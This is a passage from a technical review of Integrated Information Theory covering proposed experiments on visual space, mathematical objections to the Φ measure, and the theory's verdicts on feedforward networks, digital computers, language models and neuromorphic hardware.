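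Haun, Monai and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception*, describe the scotoma experiment. A patient looks at a central mark and sees two dots on opposite sides of the scotoma, then two dots in the healthy half of the visual field, and says which pair was further apart. The computer varies the distance between the healthy-side dots until the patient is equally likely to choose either pair. If dots 10 degrees apart across the scotoma match dots 9 degrees apart on the healthy side, the space across the scotoma has contracted by 10%. Further tasks use triangles of dots and, for a scotoma completely surrounded by healthy vision, a ring of dots around it. The researchers cannot place dots on both sides of the blind region in people with hemianopia, so they exclude these patients.

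Some patients with a small scotoma near the centre of vision report that things spanning it look compressed, which hints that experienced space contracts there. Clinicians call this compression the "thin man" phenomenon. Haun and colleagues know of only one earlier line of work that directly assessed the apparent size of space across such a scotoma, and it used rough methods on two patients.

IIT does not obviously predict contraction. *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* defines the distance between two spots as the smallest spot to which both extend. Damage removes units from inside that spot, which should make it smaller. But it also cuts the direct route between the two sides, so the smallest spot that joins them may go around the hole and include more units. In the simulated line of eight, removing D and E would leave no route, and the two halves would become separate systems with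 no defined distance between them. Unfolding a grid with a hole in it would show which effect is larger and by how much, but the protocol does not derive the predicted contraction this way.

Without a predicted size, a modest contraction would also be hard to interpret, because neurorepresentationalism allows one too. The researchers will classify each patient separately. Contractions in most patients would favour IIT, unchanged distances in most would favour active inference, and a mixture would favour neurorepresentationalism. In their simulation, 300 trials were enough to detect a shift of about 6% in one person, so an effect as small as the 3.5% in the flashing experiment could easily be missed. A large contraction would count against active inference, but it might have causes unrelated to Φ-structures. For example, cells at the edge of the damage can change what they respond to, which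 could distort distances through activity alone.

Each eye also has a natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves and there are no receptors. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that uses coloured glasses to show dots to one eye at a time. Participants judge distances across the blind spot, the size of circles around it and the curvature of movements beside it. Under IIT, there should be less experienced space in this region because less visual cortex corresponds to it.

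This is a weaker test because the cortex in question is intact and the other eye can still activate it. Earlier studies of the blind spot found little or no distortion, which fits the predictive theories better. But IIT's proponents, who express medium confidence in their prediction, gave only the direction of the effect and not its size, so a very small contraction would still agree with it.

### Inactivating cells that are already silent

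The mouse experiment comes closest to testing IIT's strict prediction. Since silent neurons contribute to experience only while they are able to fire, IIT implies that inactivating a large patch of silent visual cortex should remove the corresponding part of experienced space. *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to do this with optogenetics, a technique that adds light-sensitive proteins to neurons so that light can switch them on or off.

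1. A mouse sees two striped patches for 200 milliseconds, one on each side, and licks a left or right spout depending on which side of its midline the point halfway between them falls.
2. On some trials, red light inactivates V1 in the left half of the brain, which handles the right side of the visual field. The light spares the cells that respond to the patches and a margin of about a quarter of a millimetre around them.
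3. The background on the screen sets how active the other cells are. In pilot recordings, average firing was indistinguishable from zero with a grey background, slightly higher with a black one and higher still with a pattern of random noise.
4. In the most informative arrangement, the halfway point is on the right, so the mouse should lick right. If the right side of its space has collapsed, it should see only the left patch and lick left more often.

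The researchers give an example in which left licks rise from 20% to 50%. IIT's proponents are highly confident that left licks will rise with all three backgrounds, because the role of silent neurons is central to the theory. Supporters of neurorepresentationalism expect a rise only when the cells are active enough to influence other areas. In the pilot recordings, inactivating V1 reduced firing in a connected frontal area only when the background was random noise.

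The prediction has a problem when the cells are truly silent. If the cells under the light would not have fired during the trial anyway, keeping them silent doesn't change what the rest of the brain receives. The mouse's other neurons and its tongue should then act exactly as they would have without the light. The mouse would therefore still lick right even if, as IIT implies, half of its experienced space disappeared.

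If the mice did lick left more often, the simplest explanation would be that some of the cells were not silent. This is a real possibility, because in the pilot recordings the light reduced firing in V1 with every background, including grey. Even when average firing is statistically indistinguishable from zero, cells can still fire occasionally, and a few impulses from each of many cells could matter. Takahashi and colleagues plan further recordings to check how active the cells are and whether inactivating them affects other areas. These checks can make hidden activity less likely but cannot easily rule it out.

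Finding no change would not settle much either, because Takahashi and colleagues cannot reliably inactivate the silent parts of the higher visual areas as well, and IIT's proponents could say that these parts still provide a coarse experience of space. The protocol warns against treating a null result as evidence for or against any theory without further positive evidence. Comparing activity levels could still provide evidence about the predictive theories. Neurorepresentationalism predicts a rise with random noise but not with grey, a result that would contradict the prediction IIT's proponents registered.

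### Space in a quiet cortex

Researchers can also study what people experience when the grid is intact but nearly silent. Haun and Tononi expect a grid at background activity to support a pure experience of space, without objects in it, as may happen in some dreams and in meditation. In discussing the "pure extendedness" that people report in deep meditation, Grasso and colleagues relate this idea to a 2024 study by Melanie Boly and others. The term "contentless," sometimes used for such states, is misleading if IIT is right, because even a feeling of empty space consists of a great many spots and relations.

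A vivid experience of space in a very quiet cortex would challenge the view that richer experience always requires more activity. It would be less of a challenge to neurorepresentationalism, which gives background activity a role in visual experience. Scalp electrodes record the combined signals of very many neurons, so they could show that the cortex had become quieter but not that its grids were silent. Meditators also have to describe the state afterwards, when their brains are active again. Because meditation of this kind does not selectively disable a grid or change its connections, it cannot show that causal structure determines how the space feels.

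### Where the brain carries the contents of experience

Another adversarial collaboration, by the Cogitate Consortium, compared IIT with global neuronal workspace theory. According to the latter, a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a major part. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) reports results from 256 people who looked at pictures while researchers recorded their brain activity in several ways.

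The researchers found information about what people were seeing in visual areas at the back of the brain, in areas along its underside and in part of the frontal cortex. The prefrontal cortex carried only limited information about some features of the pictures, which is a problem for the workspace theory if those features were part of the experience. In some areas towards the back of the brain, activity also lasted as long as the picture did. Both findings fit IIT, but also any other theory that locates the contents of visual experience in sensory areas.

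IIT's proponents had also predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized while a picture remained in view, but the researchers did not find this. The paper treats the failure as a challenge to the claim that the connections within a network specify consciousness. However, synchrony is a pattern of activity, and a cause-effect structure can exist among inactive units. A defender of IIT could therefore give up the prediction about synchrony and keep the identity, but having to do so shows that the identity only loosely constrains what such recordings should look like. The experiment varied what people saw and for how long but did not change the connections in their brains, so it could not test whether the same activity in a different causal structure would feel different.

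## Whether a physical system has one definite cause-effect structure

If an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of a complex, each complex must have exactly one such structure at a time. A complex with two structures would have either two experiences at once or one experience with no particular quality. In *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, Moon (2019) imagines a mechanism that contributes both red and blue to the same place in someone's visual field. The two colors would overlap, which conflicts with IIT's axiom that every experience is definite.

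Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argue that for many physical systems the formulas give no single answer even in principle. This problem is deeper than computational difficulty, because a system could have a definite structure even if computing it took longer than the age of the universe. Their paper covered IIT 3.0, but Barrett and colleagues argued in 2026 that most of the problem remains in IIT 4.0.

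### Systems with memory

The calculation starts from the probability of each next state given only the present state. In a system with memory, the next state also depends on earlier states, so the present state alone does not determine these probabilities.

A system can appear to have memory just because its description leaves something out. Suppose a counter cycles through positions 1, 2 and 3, and an observer calls it "on" at 1 and 2 and "off" at 3. If it has just come on, it is at position 1 and will stay on at the next step, but if it was already on, it is at position 2 and will go off. The probability that "on" is followed by "on" therefore depends on how likely each position is. IIT's proponents could treat the positions as equally likely, as they do with states elsewhere, which gives a probability of 0.5.

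A system's underlying states can't always be treated as equally likely. Barrett and Mediano describe a number that goes up or down by 1 at random, and an observer who records only whether it is above a threshold. If the number is one step above the threshold, it has an even chance of still being above it after the next step, and if it is any higher, it is certain to be. If it is equally likely to be at any of the first $m$ positions above the threshold, it stays above with probability $1-1/(2m)$, which is 0.5 for one position and 0.95 for ten. But the number has no upper limit, and no probability distribution is uniform over infinitely many positions. The probability of staying above approaches 1 as $m$ grows, but this limit doesn't satisfy the definition, which requires an actual distribution.

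Barrett and Mediano argue that memory at even one grain leaves the result undefined, because IIT compares descriptions at every grain. They cite evidence of memory in the brain at scales from channels in cell membranes to electrical recordings from the scalp.

Albantakis and colleagues assume that an ideal description would start from the smallest units anyone can observe and manipulate. If nature has a bottom level with finitely many states and no memory, treating those states as equally likely would give every coarser description definite probabilities. Whether nature has such a level is a question for physics, and Barrett and colleagues point out that the most successful fundamental theories describe continuous fields in continuous time.

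*The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (Kleiner and Tull, 2020) generalizes the theory to free it from some of these assumptions. Kleiner and Tull suggest using a system's whole future course as well as its next state. Barrett and colleagues reply that the calculation must still predict one part of a system without knowing the state of another, and that if the system has memory, this requires assumptions about the past.

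### Continuous quantities

The voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously and has no precise upper or lower limit, so there is no uniform distribution over its values. Even with limits, which distribution counts as uniform would depend on the scale used to measure the voltage. For example, if a quantity between 0 and 1 is uniformly distributed, it is below 0.5 half the time, but if its square is uniformly distributed, the quantity itself is below 0.5 only a quarter of the time.

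IIT's proponents can divide the voltage into a finite number of states, but then they have to choose how many. In IIT 4.0, a unit with $k$ possible states that always stays in its current one has a φₛ of $\log_2 k$, which is 1 for two states and 8 for 256. The 2025 revision by Mayner and colleagues gives such a unit a φₛ of zero because it is deterministic. But with the amount of noise that maximizes φₛ, the value would still rise from 0.43 for two states to about 1.8 for 256.

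If φₛ kept rising as the states became finer, no grain would have the highest value. Noise may prevent this in real neurons, because selectivity falls once the states are finer than the noise. Barrett and colleagues are unsure whether the values always stay bounded.

### Choosing a grain

Albantakis and colleagues list candidate units from brain regions down to quarks, and time steps from minutes to microseconds. A neuron might have two states, firing or not, or 256 states that count its impulses. Under the theory, a complex's grain (its units, time steps and states) is the one that gives it the highest φₛ.

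This choice affects the quality of the experience. If the units of the eight-unit line were the neighbouring pairs AB, CD, EF and GH, the line would have four units and only 10 unbroken runs instead of 36. It would still be a line, but with much less detail. Because D and E are neighbours, pairing A with E, B with F, C with G and D with H would turn the line into a ring, and the space would have no ends.

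IIT 4.0 excludes the second grouping. A set of smaller units can serve as one larger unit only if its integrated information is higher than that of any set within it. A and E have no direct connection, so the pair has no integrated information. A and B are connected, but the pair would need more integrated information than either A or B has alone.

William Marshall, Graham Findlay, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi developed this approach in *Intrinsic Units* (2024), which gives a mathematical framework for comparing grains in a model whose smallest units are already known. The framework is a good answer to the complaint that the choice of grain is arbitrary. But it doesn't identify the smallest units of a neuron, and nobody has carried out the full search over space, time and states for any real system.

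### Ties in simple networks

Even a few logic gates, with no memory and only two states each, can have more than one candidate structure, because the calculation involves repeatedly selecting the largest or smallest value, and two candidates can tie. In IIT 3.0, a tie between two cuts of the same mechanism and purview doesn't affect the structure, because only the value is used. A tie between purviews matters more, because the purview is part of the structure.

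*Computing Integrated Information* (Krohn and Ostwald, 2016) examines a standard example from the 2014 paper on IIT 3.0. Gate A comes on if B or C was on, B comes on if both A and C were on, and C comes on if exactly one of A and B was on. Currently, A is on and the others are off. Under IIT 3.0, A has three possible causes tied at 0.167, one over B, one over C and one over both. The cause over both is twice as far from complete uncertainty as either of the others, so which cause is chosen can also change Φ.

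Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, wrote a program that follows every tied option under IIT 3.0. An AND gate paired with an OR gate had 83 possible values of Φ. Of ten systems from published papers, only one had a single value. A three-unit model of the yeast cell cycle had 244 values, from 0 to 0.83, although the original paper had reported only 0.09. In three of the ten systems, the possible values included both zero and positive numbers, so IIT 3.0 did not determine whether those systems were conscious.

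Researchers have proposed several ways to choose between tied purviews:

- The 2014 paper chooses the largest purview, but Hanson and Walker found that ties remain among three connected majority gates.
- Krohn and Ostwald prefer the smallest, which leaves B and C tied in their own example.
- Moon rejects all the tied candidates and takes the next best one. The argument is that removing either of two equally good causes makes no difference, so neither truly exists. Under this rule, the pair of "and" and "or" gates has a Φ of zero.

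Moon also quotes an early footnote in which Tononi wrote that only one of several equally large candidates is realized, "although which one is indeterminate". This is hard to reconcile with an identity between cause-effect structure and the quality of experience, because nothing would determine that quality.

### A tie in IIT 4.0

IIT 4.0 has new rules for ties. Albantakis and colleagues give these three for the search for a complex:

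- If a system has several equally good cause or effect states, choose the one with the most integrated information.
- If several cuts tie for weakest, choose the one with the largest undivided loss.
- If the best sets of units tie and all of them overlap, choose the next best set that is unique.

A tie can remain under these rules, as it does with the same three gates. B comes on only if both A and C were on, so by chance it would be off three times out of four. If A was off, B is certain to be off. The value of A having been off, as a cause of B being off, is the probability that A was off given that B is off, multiplied by $\log_2(1/0.75)$, which is 0.415. The calculation for C is the same, so the two causes tie.

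| Possible cause of B being off | Probability, given that B is off | φ |
|---|---|---|
| A was off | 2/3 | 0.277 |
| C was off | 2/3 | 0.277 |
| A and C were both off | 1/3 | 0.138 |

The larger purview is eliminated, but A and C still tie. B clearly has an effect, because when B is off, the probability that A will be off is 0.5, compared with 0.25 by chance.

A distinction must also agree with the cause that the whole network specifies, but this doesn't break the tie, because that cause is tied too. Only two earlier states lead to the present one. In the first, only C was on, and in the second, only A and B were on. Each has an intrinsic information of 0.5 × log₂(1/0.25) = 1 ibit. "A was off" agrees with the first state and "C was off" with the second.

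The first rule chooses the state with more integrated information. For both states, three cuts tie for the smallest loss per connection. Replacing A's inputs with noise loses 0.208 over two connections, replacing B's loses the same, and replacing both loses 0.415 over four. The second rule selects the last cut, so both states have a value of 0.415 and the tie between the states remains. The third rule doesn't break the tie either, because every smaller set of these gates has a φₛ of zero under the published version of IIT 4.0, and the three gates together form the only complex.

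The two structures differ in whether any distinction overlaps itself. In the network's next state, only C will be on. If its cause is also the state with only C on, B's distinction has A being off as both its cause and its effect, so it overlaps itself. If the cause is the state with only A and B on, cause and effect differ at every unit, so no distinction can overlap itself. Haun and Tononi matched such self-overlap to reflexivity, a basic feature of space. According to the identity, experiences with these two structures could not feel the same.

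The principle that "what exists is what exists the most" suggests a further rule of choosing the structure with the larger Φ. This rule might break the tie, but a researcher would still need a reason to think that experience follows it.

Some ties between candidate structures still leave the quality of experience definite. If a symmetrical network has two candidate structures that are mirror images, they have the same form and therefore, under IIT, the same quality.

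### Near ties and small changes

Exact ties should be rare in the brain, because no two neurons behave exactly alike. Hanson and Walker argue that ties become more common as systems grow, but they miscount. They assume there are at most $n^2$ ways to assign $n$ units of probability to $n$ states, but each of the $n$ units can go to any of the $n$ states, which gives an upper limit of $n^n$. With this higher limit, it no longer follows that large systems must have ties.

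Near ties are still a problem. Suppose A fails one time in a hundred to respond when only C was on. The cause with A and B on is then selected, with 1.009 ibits against 0.991. If A instead fails one time in a hundred when only B was on, the cause with C on is selected by the same margin. A very small change in one gate would therefore switch the network from a structure with self-overlap to one without it. IIT's proponents could accept such sudden changes in quality, but they should then expect to find some in people.

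Changes to the theory can have equally large effects, even when the gates stay the same. In IIT 3.0, gate A contributes a concept to the structure. In IIT 4.0, it contributes no distinction, because its strongest effect is to make B more likely to be on, while the network as a whole specifies that B will be off. This changes the predicted quality. Under the 2025 revision, the network is not a complex because its gates are deterministic, so the theory no longer predicts any quality for it.

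### Would a distance between structures help?

If researchers could measure how far apart two Φ-structures are, they might show that the remaining candidates are close enough to feel nearly the same. IIT 3.0 included such a measure, but it required a distance between the states of a system. Barrett and Mediano objected that the theory doesn't determine this distance when units have more than two states. For example, if one unit changes by 3 and another by 4, the distance could be 7 (the sum), 5 (by Pythagoras' theorem) or 4 (the larger change).

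IIT 3.0's distance between concepts is also oddly asymmetric. In Kleiner and Tull's formulation, it is an underlying distance multiplied by the intensity of the first concept. If the first concept has intensity 2 and the second has intensity 1, the distance from the first to the second is twice the distance from the second to the first.

IIT 4.0 avoids these problems when it calculates φ, but it has no replacement measure for comparing whole structures. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* proposes using a method that aligns people's colour structures. So far, this method uses only distances between pairs, whereas causal relations can bind three or more distinctions. An extension is in preparation. Researchers would also have to show that experiences feel alike when the method places their structures close together.

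A good measure of distance between structures would help when two structures differ only slightly in their φ values. It would not help much with the three gates, where one candidate has self-overlap and the other has none. Under a strict identity, an experience also cannot be identical to two different structures, however similar they are. Researchers looking only for explanatory correlates could accept an approximate structure, but Barrett and colleagues note that an approximation needs a well-defined target and a known limit on the error. Without these, a structure estimated from brain recordings is only a proxy for a Φ-structure, as a country's economic output is for its standard of living.

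### What remains of the account of space

These problems affect the account of space less than they affect the identity because, as Barrett and colleagues observe, the account doesn't depend on computing Φ. Inclusion, connection and fusion among unbroken runs of units follow from the layout of the grid. They would still hold under a modest change in the measure, or at a coarser grain that groups neighbouring units.

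Many other features of the simulated structure are less secure. The distinctions from sets with gaps depend on how the measure treats weak, indirect influences, and the number of spots depends on the grain. Strong IIT requires every distinction and relation to be definite, and nobody has yet shown that a patch of real cortex has a single such structure.

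## What the identity implies for feedforward networks and digital hardware

Under IIT, a system that contains no complex has no Φ-structure and therefore no experience. Strictly feedforward networks contain no complex, however intelligent their behavior. Digital computers differ because they have many feedback loops. IIT's proponents expect a computer to contain many tiny complexes, whose structures have almost nothing to do with the software.

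### A loop and its unrolled chain

Take three units in a loop, where B copies A, C copies B and A copies C. Each copy comes out right with probability 0.9. If all three units are on, they will all be on at the next step with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Replacing the connection from A to B with noise leaves B on only half the time, which lowers this probability to 0.405. Under IIT 4.0, the loss on the effect side is

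$$0.729\times\log_2\frac{0.729}{0.405}\approx 0.62\text{ ibits},$$

and the loss on the cause side is the same. No way of dividing the loop costs less, because every division severs at least one of its connections. No single unit or pair contains a loop of its own, so A, B and C together form the complex. Its Φ-structure consists of three distinctions and three relations, with a Φ of about 3.4.

Unrolling the loop means giving each moment its own copy of the units. Five layers of three units can reproduce four steps of the loop. In each layer after the first, B copies the previous layer's A, C copies its B, and A copies its C. The last layer is as likely to be in any given state as the loop is after four steps.

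Influence now runs only from earlier layers to later ones. In any set of two or more units, at least one unit receives nothing from the others. A cut that puts noise on the connections into this unit from the rest of the set severs nothing, so $q_\theta=q$ and

$$\varphi_e=q\,\log_2\frac{q}{q}=0.$$

The cut that makes the least difference determines the value of integrated information, so a single cut that makes no difference makes it zero. Each unit on its own also scores zero, because none affects its own next state. The chain therefore contains no complex, and under IIT it has no quality of experience, although it gives the same results as the loop.

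A very weak connection can reverse this result. If A in the loop matches C 51% of the time instead of 50%, which is chance, the loop's φₛ rises only from zero to about 0.012. But a structure appears all at once, and B's distinction already has its full φ of 0.76, because it depends only on B's connections with A and C. IIT's proponents can accept this, but it means that a connection with almost no influence on what a system does can determine whether there is any quality.

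If each unit in the chain had a connection to itself, the chain as a whole would still have a φₛ of zero, but single units could be complexes, each with one distinction. Showing that the whole has no experience therefore doesn't show that its parts have none. The argument also concerns physical units, and although programmers call many neural networks feedforward, the chips that run them have clocks, registers and memory, all with loops.

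### Two networks that follow a dot

In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021) simulated two networks that perform the same task but, according to IIT, differ in whether they specify anything like an experience of space. Each has seven receptors that serve as a retina, seven middle units and four muscle units that turn the eye. When a bright dot appears to one side, the active receptor tends to switch on its middle unit, which then activates muscle units to centre the dot.

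The networks differ only in the middle layer. In both, each middle unit has a connection of strength 1 to itself and an input of strength 0.4 from its receptor. Neighbouring middle units in the "grid" also influence each other through lateral connections of strength 0.075, which the "map" lacks.

Both networks usually centre the dot within 50 time steps. Grasso and colleagues ran each network 10,000 times with a wandering dot, and recorded how likely each combination of muscle states was for each active receptor. The two networks' probabilities had a correlation of 0.97. Grid units switch on a little faster than map units and switch off a little more slowly, because their neighbours support them. An experimenter could work out the dot's position from either middle layer about equally well.

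The grid and the map unfold into very different structures. The grid specifies 79 distinctions, including one for each single unit and one for each of 11 pairs. A and B form a distinction, as do A and C, which share the neighbour B, but A and D are too far apart to form one. The distinctions overlap in the ways that Haun and Tononi matched to inclusion, connection and fusion among spots. The map splits into seven separate units, each of which specifies a single distinction over itself.

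Grasso and colleagues use this to predict what would happen if someone scrambled the connections from the receptors to the middle units and rearranged the connections to the muscles to compensate. Either network would still follow the dot. But in the grid, a dot gliding across the retina would activate units in a jumbled order, so the experience would be of a dot jumping from place to place. The eye would still track the dot smoothly, so the network's behaviour would not reveal the jumps.

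The 2021 analysis predates IIT 4.0, and with these connection strengths the contrast between the grid and the map disappears under the newer formulas. When all units are off, a single grid unit has a φₛ of about 0.8 because of its strong connection to itself. The whole grid has a φₛ below 0.0001 because its lateral connections are so weak. The single units would therefore count as complexes instead of the whole grid, which would split into seven parts just as the map does. Stronger lateral connections might make the whole grid a complex again, but changing the strength of the map's existing connections could not unite it. The example still shows that lateral connections can matter to IIT without mattering much to the task, though having some of them isn't enough to make a system a single complex.

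### A small computer that simulates four units

A stored-program computer keeps its program in memory as data, so the same circuits can run different programs. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) used a very small computer of this kind to test whether a simulation specifies the same cause-effect structure as the system it simulates. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) reviews the result and proposes extending it to other kinds of hardware.

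The target is a network of four on-off units, P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117 units, including a clock, registers that hold the program, and four data units that stand for P, Q, R and S. The program encodes the target's transition probability matrix, which gives the next state for each of the network's 16 possible states. A selecting circuit called a multiplexer combines the program with the present state to produce the next one, and the clock then lets the data units change. The data units go through the same states as the target for as long as both systems run, but each step of the target takes the computer eight updates.

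| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| φₛ of the whole system | Above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for its size | 6 or less in each complex |
| Result of simulating a different target | The new target has a very different structure | The structures stay simple and much alike |

For the last comparison, the researchers replaced the target with four units that follow Rule 110, in which each cell in a row updates based on its own state and its neighbours' states. The computer needed only a new program, which changes the states of some registers but none of the connections, and its complexes hardly changed.

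Marshall and colleagues report that treating a computer's logic gates or registers as larger units does not help the case that the computer is conscious. The groups that qualify as units under IIT do not match the parts that carry out the simulation, and so much of the computer's activity passes through a few shared components that no large complex can form.

Because the computer contains 24 small complexes, IIT does not describe it as entirely without experience. Tononi and Koch (2014) likewise wrote in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* that digital computers "would experience next to nothing", even while faithfully simulating a human brain. The 24 values of Φ should not be added up, because each complex would be a separate subject with its own meagre experience. None of them would have the target's experience, or any experience of the computer as a whole.

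Marshall and colleagues argue that engineers could enlarge the computer until it could simulate any system, without removing the bottlenecks that break it up. This is plausible for computers built to the same plan, but the calculation covers one design with 117 units, and a modern processor has billions of transistors. According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that David Chalmers publicly asked why IIT should rule out consciousness in computers with the standard von Neumann architecture. The 117-unit calculation gives a detailed answer for one such computer, but the only answer for the others is the argument about bottlenecks.

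Under the 2025 revision of the theory, neither the target nor the computer contains a complex if the gates of both systems are deterministic, so the target no longer has a rich structure that the computer lacks. Marshall and colleagues plan to add randomness to a target and to a more brain-like computer that imitates it. A noisy version of the four-unit target could have a structure again, but someone would have to recalculate the result for the 117-unit computer.

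### Why IIT ignores the software

According to IIT, only the chips running an AI system are candidates for consciousness, because an experience is a structure of causes and effects among units that someone could observe and manipulate. Most people who wonder whether an AI system is conscious are thinking of the program instead.

*Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, the 2015 version of Tononi and Koch's paper, compares a simulated brain with a simulated star. A giant star bends the space and time around it, but a computer simulating one does not. The computer is as real as a brain, but it has the causal powers of a computer. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that a simulation is virtual and cannot exist by itself, so it specifies no causal structure.

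Critics object that some things do carry over to a simulation, since a simulated calculator really calculates and a simulated chess player really plays chess. The two sides disagree about whether experience is more like gravity or calculation, so the star example illustrates IIT's position without supporting it. Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes IIT as a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism because it denies consciousness to human-level AI on a conventional computer, regardless of how the AI is organized. IIT therefore conflicts with the principle of organizational invariance that Chalmers defends.

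If IIT is right, a language model's words don't indicate what quality of experience, if any, is present in the hardware. Suppose a model writes that it sees a deep red. The same chip could run a spreadsheet a moment later, and results from the small computer suggest that the chip's complexes would hardly change. The model could also produce the same sentence on hardware with a completely different causal structure. Any quality would depend on how the hardware's parts affect one another rather than on what the system computes, so even a chip that contained a large complex would not necessarily see red when its output mentions red.

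IIT's proponents consider people's words a better guide to experience than a computer's, because experience and function probably go together in humans. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to evolution and cite simulations in which simple creatures developed more integrated structures in complex environments. A language model learns to describe colours from text that people wrote, so its descriptions can be accurate without any link between experience and function in the model itself. The term "pseudo-consciousness", from the 2025 article *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* by Tononi and 12 co-authors, aptly describes what IIT would expect of a computer that talks about its feelings.

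Some researchers nevertheless apply IIT to the software. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) proposes training language models with a reward based on the theory's axioms and postulates. Such training might make a model's output more specific or coherent. But it changes the numbers stored in memory, not the chip's wiring, so under IIT there is no reason to expect a richer experience.

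### Current AI chips and possible alternatives

Many current AI systems are transformers, a kind of neural network, and run on graphics processors. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contrasts the algorithm with the hardware. The algorithm looks highly integrated because self-attention lets the representation of each token, a word or part of a word, depend on the other tokens. In the hardware, data flow in one direction through shared circuits, and the processor must repeatedly fetch numbers from a separate memory.

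This argument is based on the general layout of the hardware, with no calculation of φ. Real chips also contain feedback circuits, so their signals don't all flow in one direction. The small computer, with its many tiny complexes, is therefore probably a better model for them than the unrolled chain.

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of nervous systems, such as having many simple units that work in parallel and signal only when something happens. Some designs use memristors, components that can store a value and process signals in the same place. *From cacophony to hierarchy* suggests that combining memory and processing this way might create a more integrated causal structure. IIT does not require the parts to be biological. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are.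 According to *The Problem with Phi*, a 2015 critique, IIT attributes consciousness to a neuromorphic device with brain-like connections and dynamics, but not to a conventional computer that emulates the brain.

A neuromorphic chip does not necessarily contain a large complex. If it simulates its neurons one after another on a shared processor, or sends all their signals through a few shared links, it may have the same bottlenecks as an ordinary computer. Whether it forms a large complex depends on whether its physical units affect each other directly, in both directions, and strongly enough that the whole has a higher φₛ than any of its parts.

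Marshall and colleagues propose modelling a neuromorphic computer, programming it to imitate a simple target, and unfolding both. They list several possible results:

- The computer might have hardly any structure of its own.
- It might have a rich structure that is unrelated to the system it imitates.
- It might have a rich structure that matches the target's.

A rich but unrelated structure would be the most troubling result for anyone who hopes to learn about a machine's experience by talking to it, because the machine could imitate a person looking at the sky while having an elaborate experience of something else. To tell whether two structures match, the researchers also need a distance measure that doesn't depend on how the units are labeled, and they haven't developed one yet.

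Ordinary computers are relatively easy to analyse because their bottlenecks allow shortcuts in the calculation. Neuromorphic chips lack these bottlenecks, which gives them the best chance of a rich cause-effect structure but makes them the hardest to assess. Marshall and colleagues want to estimate φₛ by sampling states and cuts, and to check the estimates against small networks whose exact values they can compute. They also consider quantum computers, which have some built-in indeterminism and might support integration through entanglement, but this is mostly a plan for future research.

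### Large grids of idle gates

IIT also attributes much more consciousness to some simple hardware than most people would expect. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that simple networks could have enormous values of Φ. An expander is a network in which any division into two large parts cuts many connections. An expander made of logic gates can be highly integrated while doing nothing anyone would call intelligent.

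Tononi accepted this consequence and, according to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious, without an expander. An XOR gate with two inputs comes on when exactly one of them is on. Using an older version of the measure, Aaronson puts the Φ of a grid of $n$ gates at about $\sqrt{n}$. A straight cut through the middle of a 1,000-by-1,000 grid crosses only 1,000 rows, so a million gates would have a Φ of about 1,000. Adding more gates would increase Φ without limit.

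The dispute was partly about how much intuition should count. Aaronson complained in a later post that Tononi counted the cerebellum's low Φ, which people would expect, in IIT's favour, but dismissed the equally strong expectation that a grid of gates feels nothing. This is a fair complaint about intuition, although the cerebellum is a better case than the grid because clinical evidence supports what people expect of it. Pautz (2018) takes Aaronson's objection seriously but does not consider it decisive.

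Tononi also appealed to the experience of looking at a blank wall, which feels extended although nothing is happening in it. If an almost inactive grid of neurons can account for that, perhaps a grid of gates can too. Aaronson replied that seeing a wall can feel like something even if being a wall does not. This is a little unfair, since Tononi compared the gates to the visual cortex, not the wall. But it does expose a gap in his argument, because cortical grids might contribute an experience of space only as part of a living brain, and a grid on its own would then produce none.

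Barrett and colleagues try to make the conclusion less shocking by considering the quality of the experience as well as its quantity. Under IIT, an idle grid would experience an empty spatial field, without objects, thoughts or even a feeling of time, and this experience would not change as long as the gates stayed off. Barrett and colleagues call this a minimal form of experience however large the grid becomes, and argue that a high Φ should not count as "more consciousness" in the everyday sense.

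This helps with the worry that a box of gates might be more conscious than a person in every way that matters. It fits less well with IIT's account of space, in which even a blank expanse consists of an immense number of spots and relations. If the identity holds, the large grid's experience would be monotonous but also very rich. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that the grid would have one experience when assembled and no more while idle. IIT's proponents would probably disagree, since they hold that a structure present at a moment is enough for an experience, even if nothing changes.

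Under the 2025 revision, a grid of perfectly reliable gates has a φₛ of zero because its next state is certain. A grid of unreliable gates can have a nonzero φₛ, but IIT 4.0 makes it tiny for a large grid by multiplying the loss from a cut by the probability of the whole effect state. If each of a million gates fails once in a thousand steps, the probability that they all work correctly in a given step is 0.999 to the power of a million, or about 10⁻⁴³⁵. The whole grid would then have practically no integrated information, and much smaller patches would have more. If the loss still grew with the square root of a patch's size, the patches with the most integrated information would have about 500 gates.

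So IIT may not imply that a larger grid always has a larger experience. But this result also creates a problem for IIT's proponents, because the same multiplication applies to the cortex, where the units are probably less reliable than logic gates. They would have to explain how a large complex could form in the cortex when a large grid of gates breaks up.

### What a memory or processor array would need

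Computer chips contain many arrays that look like grids. *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* attributes the richness of grids to their causal powers. These powers depend on which units affect which others, so a regular layout on the chip is not enough to give an array that richness.

| Array | How its units interact | What IIT would lead one to expect |
|---|---|---|
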